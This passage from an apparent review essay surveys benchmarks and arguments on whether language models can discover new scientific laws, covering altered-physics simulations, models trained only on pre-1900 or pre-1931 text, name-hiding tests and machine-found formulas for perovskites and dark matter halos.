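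A proposal can also sound original because the reviewer doesn't know its source. In 2025, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 machine-written research proposals. The experts judged that 24% closely paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing work. These studies all used models from around 2024 and measured the novelty of whole proposals, so a proposal that applies a known technique to a known problem can score well without containing a new concept.

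Mao (2026), in *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery*, judged machine-generated questions against later papers instead of the reviewers' predictions. A program looked for conflicts between papers published before 2021 on the atmospheres of distant planets, and a language model turned the conflicts into questions. Later papers had answered two of the ten final questions, partly addressed seven, and raised the last without resolving it. One question was whether a surprisingly low water reading for one planet was real, and reanalyses in 2025 found that it was not.

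This is a sensible way to test questions, but the result is weaker than it looks. Mao froze the collection of papers at the end of 2020 but did not freeze the language model's training text, so the model may have known which questions later mattered. A human reviewer also sorted the conflicts and rewrote some of the questions. Only one of the 16 candidate conflicts the reviewer examined was a real contradiction. The questions are about water, winds and clouds on named planets, which astronomers were already measuring.

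## Tests in worlds with altered laws

A language model trained on physics textbooks can state the law of gravity without analyzing any measurements. Researchers can rule out such recall by simulating a world with a different law. Suppose the force between two masses falls with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. Doubling the distance then divides the force by about 2.8, not 4. A model that repeats Newton's law will be wrong, and it can find the right exponent only from measurements made in that world.

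In an altered-law test of this kind, a model can't recall the answer, but it can still recall much of what leads to it, such as that the force probably grows with both masses and falls with some power of the distance. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much of the law the designers changed and whether the world contains anything that isn't listed in the measurements.

### Altered textbook equations

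In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) started from 12 textbook laws, including Coulomb's law, Snell's law and the law of radioactive decay. They wrote each law as a tree, as genetic programming does, and changed one or two of its operators or numbers to make an easy version. One or two further changes made a medium version, and one or two more made a hard one. They put each of the 108 altered laws into three set-ups, making 324 tasks.

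The agent collects its own data rather than receiving a table. It chooses values for the inputs, such as two masses and a distance, and the program returns the result. In the simplest set-up, the result is the quantity that the law predicts. In the others, the law is one equation in a larger system, so the agent may have to infer the force from a body's motion, using other equations given in the prompt. The main score is the share of tasks in which the agent finds the true form of the law, whatever its constants.

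GPT-5 did best of the 11 models, with an overall score of 75.9%. In the simplest set-up it found 90.3% of the easy laws and 87.5% of the hard ones, so changing the laws further from their textbook forms hardly affected its accuracy. Making the surrounding system more complicated had a much larger effect, reducing GPT-5's score on the hard laws to 40.3% in the most complicated set-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69.4% to 16.7% in the same comparison. Small measurement errors also sharply reduced accuracy, by about half in *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

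These models are more than a year old, so the scores are only a starting point. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out a more lasting limit of the design, which is that the agent already knows the relevant variables in each task. The agent can add only a formula, as in ordinary symbolic regression.

### Particles under unfamiliar forces

Wiemann and colleagues built 22 simulated worlds in which particles move under unusual laws, and some of the worlds contain things that the agent can't see. The opening prompt warns that physics may differ from our own but gives no hint of how. A session then runs as follows:

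1. The agent places test particles and chooses their positions, their velocities and the times at which to measure them. In some worlds it also sets a mass or charge.
2. The simulator returns the particles' paths, with random errors in the positions.
3. The agent can write a candidate law as a Python function and have a tool fit its constants to the data so far.
4. After at most 16 rounds, the agent submits a final function and a short explanation in words.

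To pass, the function must predict the paths of new particles with a mean squared error below 10% of the variance of those paths. Claude Opus 4.6 must also give the explanation at least 9 out of 10 on a rubric that people wrote for that world. Each model had five attempts at every world. The table shows six of the eleven models, and four of the other five never passed.

| Model | Typical prediction error | Mean explanation score (out of 1) | Passed on one attempt | Passed within five |
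| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.002 | 0.59 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.1 | 0.33 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.28 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7 | 0.29 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

The jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 suggests that scores on this test go out of date quickly.

GPT-5.5 solved a world in which a fixed particle alternately attracts and repels a moving one. It gave the acceleration as

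a = −0.8 (p₁/p₂) cos(πt/2) / r

where p₁ is the strength of the source, p₂ the inertia of the moving particle, r the distance between them and t the time. Negative values mean attraction. With p₁ = p₂ = 1 and r = 2, the particle accelerates towards the source at 0.4 when t is 0, not at all when t is 1, and away from it at 0.4 when t is 2. The true factor was 0.796, and the explanation received full marks.

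Two runs by Claude Opus 4.7 on the same world, differing only in random seed, show how much the choice of experiments matters. In one, the agent noticed that the velocities rose and fell, took measurements over longer times, and found the law after four rounds. In the other, it guessed a steady force from the early motion and then measured at even shorter times. At t = 0.1, the force is still within about 2% of its full strength, so such measurements could only confirm the mistake. The agent submitted the steady-force law in round five, with 11 rounds unused.

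In the dark matter world, the agent has to infer unseen bodies from their pull, as Le Verrier did. It sees 20 background particles and the five test particles it controls, but ten more particles, which never appear in the data, also pull on the test particles. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made five attempts each, and neither ever proposed unseen particles. In one run, GPT-5.5 added a spring-like pull towards the centre, and its explanation scored 2 out of 10. Claude Opus 4.7 assigned the visible particles a stronger pull. In one run it measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could account for, and it attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion.

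The models already had the concept of unseen matter, since dark matter is in any astronomy textbook, and the prompt included a warning about unusual physics. The task was harder than Le Verrier's in one way, because ten unseen particles in a plane have 20 coordinates and a submitted law can have only five fitted constants. The agent would have had to work out most of the positions itself. That could account for poor predictions, but it doesn't account for why none of the ten explanations mentions unseen matter.

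The two models also failed all ten runs in a world where 30 fixed particles belong to three hidden kinds, with strengths of +1, +3 and −2. Each submitted law gave all 30 the same strength. An agent could have measured this intrinsic property by releasing test particles close to one fixed particle at a time, but neither model tried this. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out separate strengths from the data and then discarded them as overfitting. BACON.5 had a rule for storing such values as properties, whereas these agents had to decide for themselves whether the differences were real.

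The strongest models also struggled with a hidden extra dimension, which makes the force fall as 1/r² at short distances and 1/r at long ones. Of the public worlds, this one comes closest to a new framework. But a model could predict the same motion with a formula that switches between the two powers, so only its explanation could show that it had thought of an extra dimension.

### When the explanation decides

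GPT-5.5 predicted motion more accurately than Claude Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then refine its constants instead of rethinking it. GPT-5.5 gained little in pass rate or explanation score after the fourth round, while Claude Opus 4.7 kept improving up to round 16.

Claude Opus 4.7 also classified the 50 runs in which either model missed the prediction target on the 11 public worlds. In 9 of GPT-5.5's 20 failures, the main problem was that it never considered the right kind of law. In another 8, its code broke down when particles passed very close to each other. Four of those 8 came from a world with an ordinary inverse-square attraction, where GPT-5.5 had found the right force, so its pass rate somewhat understates what it discovered. Claude Opus 4.7 failed most often because its experiments could not distinguish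 between rival hypotheses.

Requiring an explanation guards against formulas that merely fit the data, but the score then depends on the rubric. One world uses a "fractional" field equation with an exponent α, which in a plane gives a force proportional to r^(2α−3). Qwen3.5 proposed an inverse-square force with a coefficient of about 0.16 and predicted the new paths almost perfectly. The judge gave it 5 out of 10 for missing the fractional operator. If α is ½, however, the force is exactly inverse-square, with a coefficient of 1/(2π), or 0.159, and Wiemann and colleagues quote that value for this world. Qwen3.5 had probably found the right force and lost marks for describing it in ordinary terms. Elsewhere, the judge was more lenient, giving Claude Opus 4.7 full marks for describing an outward push that grows with distance, although the explanation never used the cosmologists' term, Hubble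 flow.

### Laws from current research

Simulated particles are very different from the data most scientists work with. In September 2026, Huang, Liu and colleagues released SciLaws-Bench, the benchmark in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* It contains 118 problems from current research in six disciplines, with topics that include earthquakes, crystals and the efficiency of chillers, and uses each problem twice.

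In the real setting, the agent receives existing scientific data and tries to find a formula that predicts held-out data better than the published ones. GPT-6 averaged 51 on a scale where 50 equals the best published formula and 100 is perfect.

In the parallel setting, the agent being tested has to find a hidden law that nobody has published. Other language-model agents proposed ways to extend a published formula, such as giving a law of earthquake shaking an extra term for the energy that the ground absorbs. Another model chose the most plausible version. Huang and colleagues fitted its constants to the real data and built a simulator, which the agent being tested can query up to ten times. GPT-6 recovered the full hidden law in 42% of the tasks, and GPT-4o-mini never did.

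Huang and colleagues also tested directly how much the models remembered. They gave each of the 14 models only the names, units and typical ranges of the variables, and asked five times for the standard formula. A formula counted as recalled if at least three answers had the published form. Eleven of the 118 formulas were recalled by every model, and 46 by none. GPT-6 recalled 34% of the 118, compared with 76% of the Feynman equations. This supports the suspicion that much of language models' success on the Feynman equations comes from memory.

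Familiarity with a formula helped the models recover the published part of a hidden law but not the whole law. Recovery of the published part fell from 92% for formulas that every model recalled to 61% for those that none recalled, while full recovery stayed at 12% to 13%. All 14 models found the published part of a law based on the Beer–Lambert law of light absorption, but none found the rest. Models that found the published part of a law also found the full law about one time in five on unfamiliar problems and one time in seven on familiar ones. A well-known formula may discourage further search, or the familiar problems may have had harder additions.

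GPT-6 still recovered 39% of the full laws on the 46 unfamiliar problems, which is much better evidence of inference than a high score on textbook equations. However, language models wrote the new terms, as in the benchmark by Shojaee and colleagues, and this may make those terms easier to guess.

The agent again receives the variables in advance, so it can add only composite variables. The 52 problems that cover several groups, such as different crystals, also involve constants specific to each group, much like intrinsic properties. But the submission format has a slot for these constants, and the prompt explains its purpose.

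### Good fit without the right law

The real setting has a separate score for scientific validity. For each problem, Huang and colleagues took requirements from the literature, such as that a quantity must never be negative or must level off at high pressure. They compared pairs of models on the same problem. The formula that fitted better was also more valid in 53.6% of 9,279 comparisons, counting ties as half, where no relation would give 50%. Ties pull the figure towards 50%, but even when the difference in fit was large, agreement rose only to 66.4%.

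Qwen3.7-Max had the best fit of any model on the absorption of neutrons by gold, but its formula included a second peak that the data don't contain. GPT-5.4-mini tried six kinds of formula for the structure of the proton, using data that stopped at an energy scale of 1.83. They fitted about equally well, so the training data weren't enough to determine which was right. Their predictions at 5.85, the far end of the held-out data, ranged from 0.09 to 1.02.

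Two problems show that fit and structural recovery can come apart in both directions. For carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, GPT-5.5 fitted the real measurements with a cubic trend and three yearly cycles, and it easily beat the published formula. In the parallel version, where the hidden law was an exponential, it submitted a quadratic and earned credit only for the trend. For the bending of light in crystals, its formula for the real data was worse than the published one, yet in the parallel version it recovered the hidden law completely:

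n² = A + B/(λ² − C) + Dλ²

Here n is the refractive index, λ is the wavelength, and A, B, C and D are constants for each crystal.

### Choosing the right candidate

In the carbon dioxide problem, GPT-5.5 had fitted an exponential, which is the right kind of law, before it submitted the quadratic. To see how common this is, Huang and colleagues recovered the formulas that agents had tried on 66 of the real-data problems and scored them on the held-out data. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4-mini's best candidate scored 0.14 higher than its submission on average. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was 0.03 to 0.04. Some of the weaker models found candidates about as good as those of the leading models but submitted worse ones.

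Running a weak model many times doesn't solve this. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini make 20 attempts at each problem. The best of 20 beat the best of five by 4.5 points for fit and 5.3 for validity, but when the model itself chose the attempt, it gained less than 2 points on either. Part of the gap is unavoidable because the best attempt is the one that does best on data the model never saw, so even an excellent judge of the training data would sometimes choose another.

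Better record-keeping seems to help. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) first looked at why a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, failed on NewtonBench. Most often, the agent made claims that its own data did not support. In about a quarter of the failures, it recognised conflicting evidence but kept its hypothesis. The researchers then built a scaffold that records whether each experiment supports or conflicts with each hypothesis, has the model choose among four candidates at a time, and makes it review the whole record before submitting. With three smaller models, the scaffold raised accuracy on NewtonBench by up to 19.9% relative to the best alternative scaffold, and cut prediction errors on the DiscoverPhysics worlds by up to 94.1%.

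### Worlds described in everyday words

All these agents work with numbers and named variables. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, July 2026) instead describes imaginary worlds in plain language. In one, a block reaches full speed the instant a steady pull begins. The model had to find rules that explain 10 to 12 such observations, restate those rules precisely, predict what would happen in new situations and review its own work. It was not allowed to use words such as "mass" or "energy". Zhang ran five trials per model in each world.

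| World | Main rule | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F = mv | A push sets an object's speed, not its acceleration | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | Heavier things fall faster, and a pushed object stops when the push does | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Decay | Every measured quantity shrinks by 1% a second | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

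The pass rates are hard to interpret because a single fault fails a whole trial. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions every time, but it failed three trials because its list of rules was repetitive or poorly organised. Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures were more serious, as it fell back on ordinary physics in four of its five trials in that world.

In the decay world, the models got the direction of change right in all 60 numerical predictions but the size wrong in 23. According to Zhang, this was usually because a model assumed that energy was the decaying quantity. Energy depends on the square of speed, so if energy falls by 1% a second, speed falls by only about 0.5%.

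However, the decay rule is also flawed, because it can't hold for every measured quantity. The height of a small swing is proportional to the square of its width, so if the width shrinks by 1% a second, the height must shrink by about 2%. Some answers that Zhang marked as wrong may therefore have been reasonable attempts to keep the world consistent.

The models were also poor at checking their own work. In 67% to 83% of the trials that contained an error, depending on the world, the model's review reported none.

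### Limits of these tests

Huang and colleagues ran every reasoning model at its medium reasoning level. Wiemann and colleagues used the default levels, which were medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Claude Opus 4.7. Both models might do better with more time to reason, and Wiemann and colleagues call their scores a lower bound.

Language models did much of the marking. Five experts checked a sample of the marks in SciLaws-Bench, and the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, gave the same structural score as the experts in two thirds of cases. Nearly all the other scores differed by one step on a five-step scale. This agreement is good enough for averages, but full recovery requires the top score, so one-step errors make GPT-6's 42% less certain than it looks.

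Neither DiscoverPhysics nor SciLaws-Bench reports scores for human scientists. A physicist given 16 rounds of noisy measurements might also fail to find ten invisible particles. Without human scores, a pass rate of 50% helps rank models but doesn't show whether they are better or worse at discovery than people.

Warning an agent that physics may be different also removes part of the difficulty, because scientists have to decide for themselves when to doubt an accepted law. The warning could encourage the agent to invent strange laws where none exist. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) controls for that risk by including one simulated room that obeys ordinary physics, alongside 14 that each change one law.

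People designed the DiscoverPhysics worlds, and physicists have already written about the unusual features of the public ones, such as short-range forces, dark matter and extra dimensions. A model that solves one of these worlds has worked out which known idea fits the data. To test whether a model could have produced the idea itself, researchers would need one whose training text did not contain that idea.

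## Models trained only on text from before a discovery

A model trained only on text from before a discovery can't have learned about it from that text. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system this way to test whether it has human-level general intelligence. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (February 2026), he would train the system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

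Researchers would have to train such a system from scratch. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling an existing model to ignore everything after 1911 doesn't reliably work, especially when the later knowledge is only indirectly relevant to a question.

The choice of cutoff year also matters. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity (1905) and the equivalence principle (1907), the idea that nobody inside a small closed room could tell gravity from acceleration. A system trained on those papers would still have to develop a new framework, replacing gravitational force with curved spacetime, but it would already have the physical idea that set Einstein on that path. Testing whether a system could think of that idea itself would require a cutoff before 1907.

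### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis (2026) is a language model with an earlier cutoff. It has 3.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on about 22 billion tokens (word fragments) of text from before 1900. Hla filtered the text to remove later material and used modern language models as teacher and judge in part of the training.

Hla reported partial successes on two problems that Einstein solved. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light frees more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, whereas light of a higher frequency does. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light delivers its energy in packets whose size depends on the frequency. The other was the elevator thought experiment, which leads to the equivalence principle. Hla had doubts about how much these answers showed.

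There are two good reasons to doubt that such a model makes the discovery unaided. First, Philipp Lenard published the finding about brightness and energy in 1902, so a model trained on earlier text can learn of it only from the prompt. Whoever writes the prompt knows which observations turned out to matter, whereas a physicist in 1902 had to pick Lenard's result out of a great many others. Second, the modern teacher and judge have been exposed to quantum theory and relativity. If they favour answers that resemble either, some of the solution can enter through the training even when the historical text contains nothing modern.

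### Talkie and leaked text

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, described a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Some later information still got into its training data, although they call such "vintage" models "contamination-free by construction". An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The full version could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

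Later text gets into the training data when a library catalogue misdates a modern document, or when an old book has a newer introduction or footnotes. Such additions are especially dangerous for a test of discovery, because a treatise on mechanics from the 1890s, reprinted with an editor's note on relativity, would pass for an old document and contain the answer. Modern text-recognition models also sometimes insert modern facts into scans of old pages, so Levine and colleagues used older software, even though it makes more spelling errors.

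Researchers have two main ways to look for leaks. They can ask the model about dated events, as *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does with 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff reveals a leak, but one about an earlier event proves little, since the model may have learned it from a modern history book that slipped into the training text. Researchers can also measure how well a model predicts descriptions of each year's events, since its predictions should get worse after the cutoff. Talkie's predictions get worse after 1930, most of all for the 1950s and 1960s. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which tests a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, found that models trained on older text showed a rise in error whether or not their text ended in 1840, so a rise doesn't confirm that the cutoff worked. Both methods also test knowledge of public events,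 so a model that had read a stray footnote about spacetime could still pass.

### What a failure would show

A model's success is suspect if later text may have leaked into its training data. A failure is at least as hard to interpret, because these models have weaknesses unrelated to originality.

Part of the weakness comes from the quality of the text. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on old books scanned with conventional software learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to 70%. They also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on web text, using the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and arithmetic but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 only halved the overall gap.

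Talkie's reasoning is limited too. Given a few examples of Python, a programming language created decades after its cutoff, it can write some correct programs, but only single lines or small changes to the examples. Its best program was a decoder, which it wrote by changing a plus sign to a minus in an example function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward. Nobody would expect a system at this level to derive the field equations of general relativity, even if it had the right idea.

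Language is another obstacle to Hassabis's version of the test. Talkie's training text is mostly English, because its makers wanted to check documents they could read well. Einstein published in German, and the geometry he needed was mainly in German, French and Italian. A model trained on English text with a 1911 cutoff could lack much of what Einstein had read.

A comparison model like the modern twin could also help researchers interpret a failure. They could train a second model of the same size on the same old text plus some textbooks on relativity. If that model couldn't explain or apply the theory either, the first model's failure would not be evidence about its ability to make discoveries. Levine and colleagues have not reported a test of this kind or any attempt at a major discovery, though they suggest later inventions such as the helicopter and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable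 numbers as targets. They planned a model at the level of GPT-3, from 2020, and estimated that more than a trillion tokens of historical text are available. That should be enough to train a model as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far less capable than current models.

### Hiding the names

Another approach uses a modern model and disguises the history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) gave pairs of rival explanations to an open model with 20 billion parameters and asked which explanation in each pair was the reinterpretation, meaning the one that changed how scientists understood the existing evidence.

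Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's relativity share a mathematical factor but use different concepts. In 1887 an experiment failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains that Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shorten just enough to hide the effect. Einstein dropped the ether and changed the concepts of space and time instead. Both theories contain the factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is an object's speed and c is the speed of light.

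The study used three historical pairs of explanations and two invented pairs. The model saw each pair 12 times with the real names, 12 times with arbitrary labels instead of names, and 12 times with arbitrary labels and no figures for how well each explanation fitted the data. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reinterpretation and rival | Names shown | Names hidden | Names and fit hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
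| Relativity, or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals, or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy, or dust that dims distant supernovae | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two invented pairs | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model still got the relativity pair right after the renaming because the square root in relativity is recognisable whatever the letters are called. Excluding that pair, the model was right only 35% of the time with the names hidden. The study concludes that on these episodes the model behaved as though it was recalling the answer instead of judging it, and makes no claim about other episodes.

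The invented pairs don't fit this conclusion well. The model can't have read about episodes that the researchers made up, yet hiding the names cut its accuracy on them from 83% to 25%. The names must have helped it reason, perhaps by indicating what kind of thing each term referred to. A human physicist would also struggle to judge a theory if every noun were a code word. Hiding the names probably removes meaning as well as cues for recall, so the drop from 87% to 48% probably overstates how much the model relied on recall. The model was also small and much less capable than the best ones, and five pairs are very few.

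### Zahavy's argument from the elevator

So far, researchers have argued about whether language models could ever make a step like Einstein's more than they have tested it. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that they can't, using general relativity as his test case. He divides reasoning into induction, which finds patterns in data; deduction, which works out what follows from given premises; and abduction, which invents a hypothesis to explain something surprising. He grants that machines are good at the first two.

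He argues that induction could not have produced general relativity, because the data gave almost no sign that Newton was wrong. The only known anomaly was an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds (about an eightieth of a degree) per century. Le Verrier, who had found Neptune from the irregular motion of Uranus, attributed the drift to another unseen planet, Vulcan. A program that favors short descriptions of data would probably do the same, since adding a planet is a much smaller change than adopting a new geometry.

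Deduction could not have produced general relativity either, because deduction needs premises. Zahavy thinks a current language model could plausibly derive the theory if someone supplied Einstein's principles. It might even avoid his worst mistake. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them, because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. The error delayed them by two years, and machines are good at checking assumptions of this kind.

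Einstein arrived at the equivalence principle by imagining a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, and they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would under gravity. Einstein concluded that the two situations were the same. Zahavy thinks Einstein could reach this conclusion only by simulating a bodily experience, which a system trained on text can't do. He proposes using a world model, a learned simulator in which an AI system can act, for example by cutting an elevator's cable, and see what happens. He limits the claim to the physical sciences.

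Zahavy is right that Mercury did not lead Einstein to the theory, but he describes another kind of error signal himself. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with special relativity, in which nothing travels faster than light. That conflict is visible in the written theories, and Zahavy accepts that a language model might find it. Experiments had also shown that inertial and gravitational mass agree to about one part in a billion, and Newton's theory gives no reason why they should. A preference for short descriptions could lead a program to merge the two, as AI-Newton did, although getting from there to curved spacetime would take much more.

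The elevator thought experiment gives his remedy only limited support. Newtonian mechanics already predicts what the physicist in the box would see, so a simulator built on Newton's laws would show objects falling together without any sign that those laws were wrong. Einstein's contribution was to treat the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, an exact coincidence in Newton's theory, as an identity. Experience may have helped him notice the coincidence, but the simulator can't supply that interpretation.

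The October study gives several examples from particle physics of new concepts that did not come from bodily experience. Physicists introduced "colour", a property of quarks, because without it a known particle made of three identical quarks would have broken a basic rule of quantum theory. They predicted the charm quark because it would make certain reactions, which had not been observed, cancel out in the equations. These cases support Zahavy's claim that fitting data is not enough, but they count against his view that bodily experience is what is missing. According to the study, what is missing is a formal theory in which a discovery program could prove theorems.

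Other critics have suggested ways to reach Einstein's equations without his elevator thought experiment. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes one reply to Zahavy, which is that Richard Feynman later reached the equations mostly by deduction, starting from special relativity and a hypothetical particle that carries gravity. This shows that the thought experiment isn't the only route, but Feynman relied on quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1915, and he knew which equations he was trying to reach.

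### Does a mistake have to cost something?

Balani and Panda agree that language models can't make the jump, but they reject Zahavy's explanation. Their counterexample is Max Planck, who in 1900 studied the light that hot objects give off. Classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate more and more energy at higher frequencies, without limit, which makes the total infinite. Planck avoided this by assuming that matter exchanges energy with light only in lumps of size

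E = hν

where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. At high frequencies a single lump is larger than the heat energy usually available, so little radiation comes out. He needed no imagined experience to get there.

What drove him, they argue, was that the error had become too costly to tolerate. They turn this into a condition on any system that is to invent a new axiom, which is that its physical cost of operation must rise with the size of its error:

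∂E_cost/∂ε > 0

Here ε is the distance between the system's prediction and the truth. A language model with fixed weights doesn't meet the condition, since a false sentence takes no more electricity to produce than a true one. The cited evidence comes from tests of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Its accuracy fell from 100% on familiar results to 17% on problems unlike its training data, while the entropy of its output, a measure of its uncertainty, changed by only 0.011 nats.

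Planck is a good counterexample to the claim that bodily experience is necessary, but a poor example for Balani and Panda's own theory. He first found his radiation formula in October 1900 by fitting new measurements, and only then looked for assumptions that would justify it. Shalyt and colleagues class the early formula with Kepler's laws, as an equation that fitted the data without explaining it. Many historians also doubt that the prediction of infinite total energy had much to do with Planck's thinking, and the name "ultraviolet catastrophe" dates from 1911. In any case, that prediction did not make Planck's brain use more energy. Balani and Panda do not distinguish between the energy that a theory predicts, the professional consequences of defending an unpopular idea, and the power consumption of a computer.

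Their mathematical argument also has a gap. They prove that a model's output entropy depends only on its weights, settings and input text, and infer that entropy can't depend on whether a problem is unfamiliar. But an unfamiliar problem is a different input text, so the entropy could well be higher. The Llama results show that one family of models was badly calibrated on one set of tasks.

The best version of Balani and Panda's idea may not need special hardware. A search like LLM-SR's gives low scores to formulas that fit badly and discards them, and an agent that keeps working until its formula fits will use more computing time the longer it is wrong. Such an agent arguably meets their condition already. Balani and Panda propose testing the theory by building a system with the required coupling and seeing whether its hypotheses hold up better as problems get harder, but they haven't done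 this.

### What researchers reward

Shalyt and colleagues put more of the blame on the people who build these systems. Early programs such as BACON looked for explicit laws, whereas the best-known recent ones, such as AlphaFold for proteins and GraphCast for weather, predict very well without stating any. Physicists can ask which assumption is wrong when a theory like Newton's fails, but the makers of a pure predictor retrain it. A network that missed Mercury's drift would learn to predict the extra 43 arcseconds, and nobody would learn what causes them.

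Language models do state theories, but Shalyt and colleagues think their training pulls them towards the scientific consensus, and revolutionary ideas look wrong at first to people who hold the consensus view. They want systems that can keep pursuing an unpopular idea for a long time while gathering evidence for and against it. Persistence alone isn't enough, since GPT-5.5 often kept its first law and adjusted the constants in the altered-law tests when it needed a different law.

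They also recommend rewarding simple theories. This is sensible, but another experiment in the October study shows that the reward needs care. It tested simplified descriptions of chaotic systems by checking whether each description could predict its own future. A description that replaces every state with zero is as simple as possible and predicts its own future perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 systems. It always failed a second test, which checked whether chosen measurements could be reconstructed from the description.

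Shalyt and colleagues acknowledge that physics may have no simple, testable revolution left to find, which would also explain why people haven't produced one for decades. They think it is too early to conclude this, and propose testing machines in invented worlds and with historical cutoffs. If machines could find new theories in both settings but still found none in the real world, the remaining problems might be the obstacle. So far, models still fail in many invented worlds, and no model with a historical cutoff is strong enough for its failure to count as evidence. Even passing both tests would show only that a machine could find the kinds of theories people had already found or invented.

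## Results that were new to science

No model can recall a formula that nobody has written down, but such a formula may still contain nothing but old concepts.

### A rule for perovskites

Perovskites are crystals used in solar cells and catalysts. They have the formula ABX₃, where A and B are positive ions and X is a negative one such as oxide or chloride. Six X ions surround each B ion, and the larger A ions fill the gaps between these groups. Many other ABX₃ compounds crystallise differently, and chemists want to know which will form perovskites before they try to make them. Since the 1920s they have used Victor Goldschmidt's tolerance factor,

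t = (r_A + r_X) / (√2 (r_B + r_X))

where each r is the radius of an ion. It comes from geometry. In the ideal crystal, the distance from A to X is √2 times the distance from B to X, so ions that fit perfectly give t = 1.

Bartel, Sutton and colleagues (2018), in *New Tolerance Factor to Predict the Stability of Perovskite Oxides and Halides*, tested this rule on 576 compounds with known structures. It classified 74% of them correctly, but only 33% of the iodides. They then used SISSO, a method that builds a huge number of formulas from supplied quantities and keeps the ones that best separate the two classes. From 460 of the compounds it found

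τ = r_X/r_B − n_A (n_A − (r_A/r_B) / ln(r_A/r_B))

where n_A is the charge of the A ion (its oxidation state). A value below 4.18 predicts a perovskite. This rule was right for 92% of all 576 compounds and 94% of the 116 that Bartel and colleagues had held out.

For example, t is about 1.0 for both LaAlO₃ and NaBeCl₃, so the old rule classifies both as perovskites, but only LaAlO₃ is one. With standard radii, τ is about 1.8 for LaAlO₃ and 5.8 for NaBeCl₃, which classifies both correctly. Bartel and colleagues explain that beryllium is too small to hold six chloride ions, which makes r_X/r_B large. But that term accounts for only about a third of the difference in τ. Nearly all the rest comes from the charge of the A ion, whose effect has no such simple explanation. The logarithm hardly matters when A is two to four times the size of B, but it makes τ very large when the two are nearly equal,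 which rules out compounds whose A ion is too small for the gap.

The researchers supplied the radii, the charges, several other atomic properties and the experimental results. SISSO chose which properties to use and added a composite variable, and people interpreted parts of it. In one test, the rule classified 91% of 918 double perovskite formulas correctly, but 868 of them are perovskites, so labeling every formula a perovskite would have scored 95%.

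Materials scientists have since used τ widely to screen candidate compounds, but it hasn't displaced the older rule as an explanation. *Band-like Carriers in a Soft, Anharmonic Lattice* (2026), a review of lead-halide perovskites, gives Goldschmidt's factor as the classical answer to which ions combine to form a perovskite, and treats it as a heuristic rather than a law.

### The density around dark matter halos

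Shalyt and colleagues list a formula for dark matter among AI's new laws. It comes from *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020). Dark matter collects in clumps called halos. The task was to use simulation data to predict how dense the matter is around a halo from the masses, positions and velocities of its neighbours.

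There are too many neighbours to search for a formula directly. Cranmer and colleagues first trained a graph network, like the one later used on orbits. They then used Eureqa to find one formula for the message that the network computes for each pair of halos, and another for turning the summed messages into a prediction. If each formula has a billion candidates, searching for them separately means checking two billion candidates instead of a billion billion combinations.

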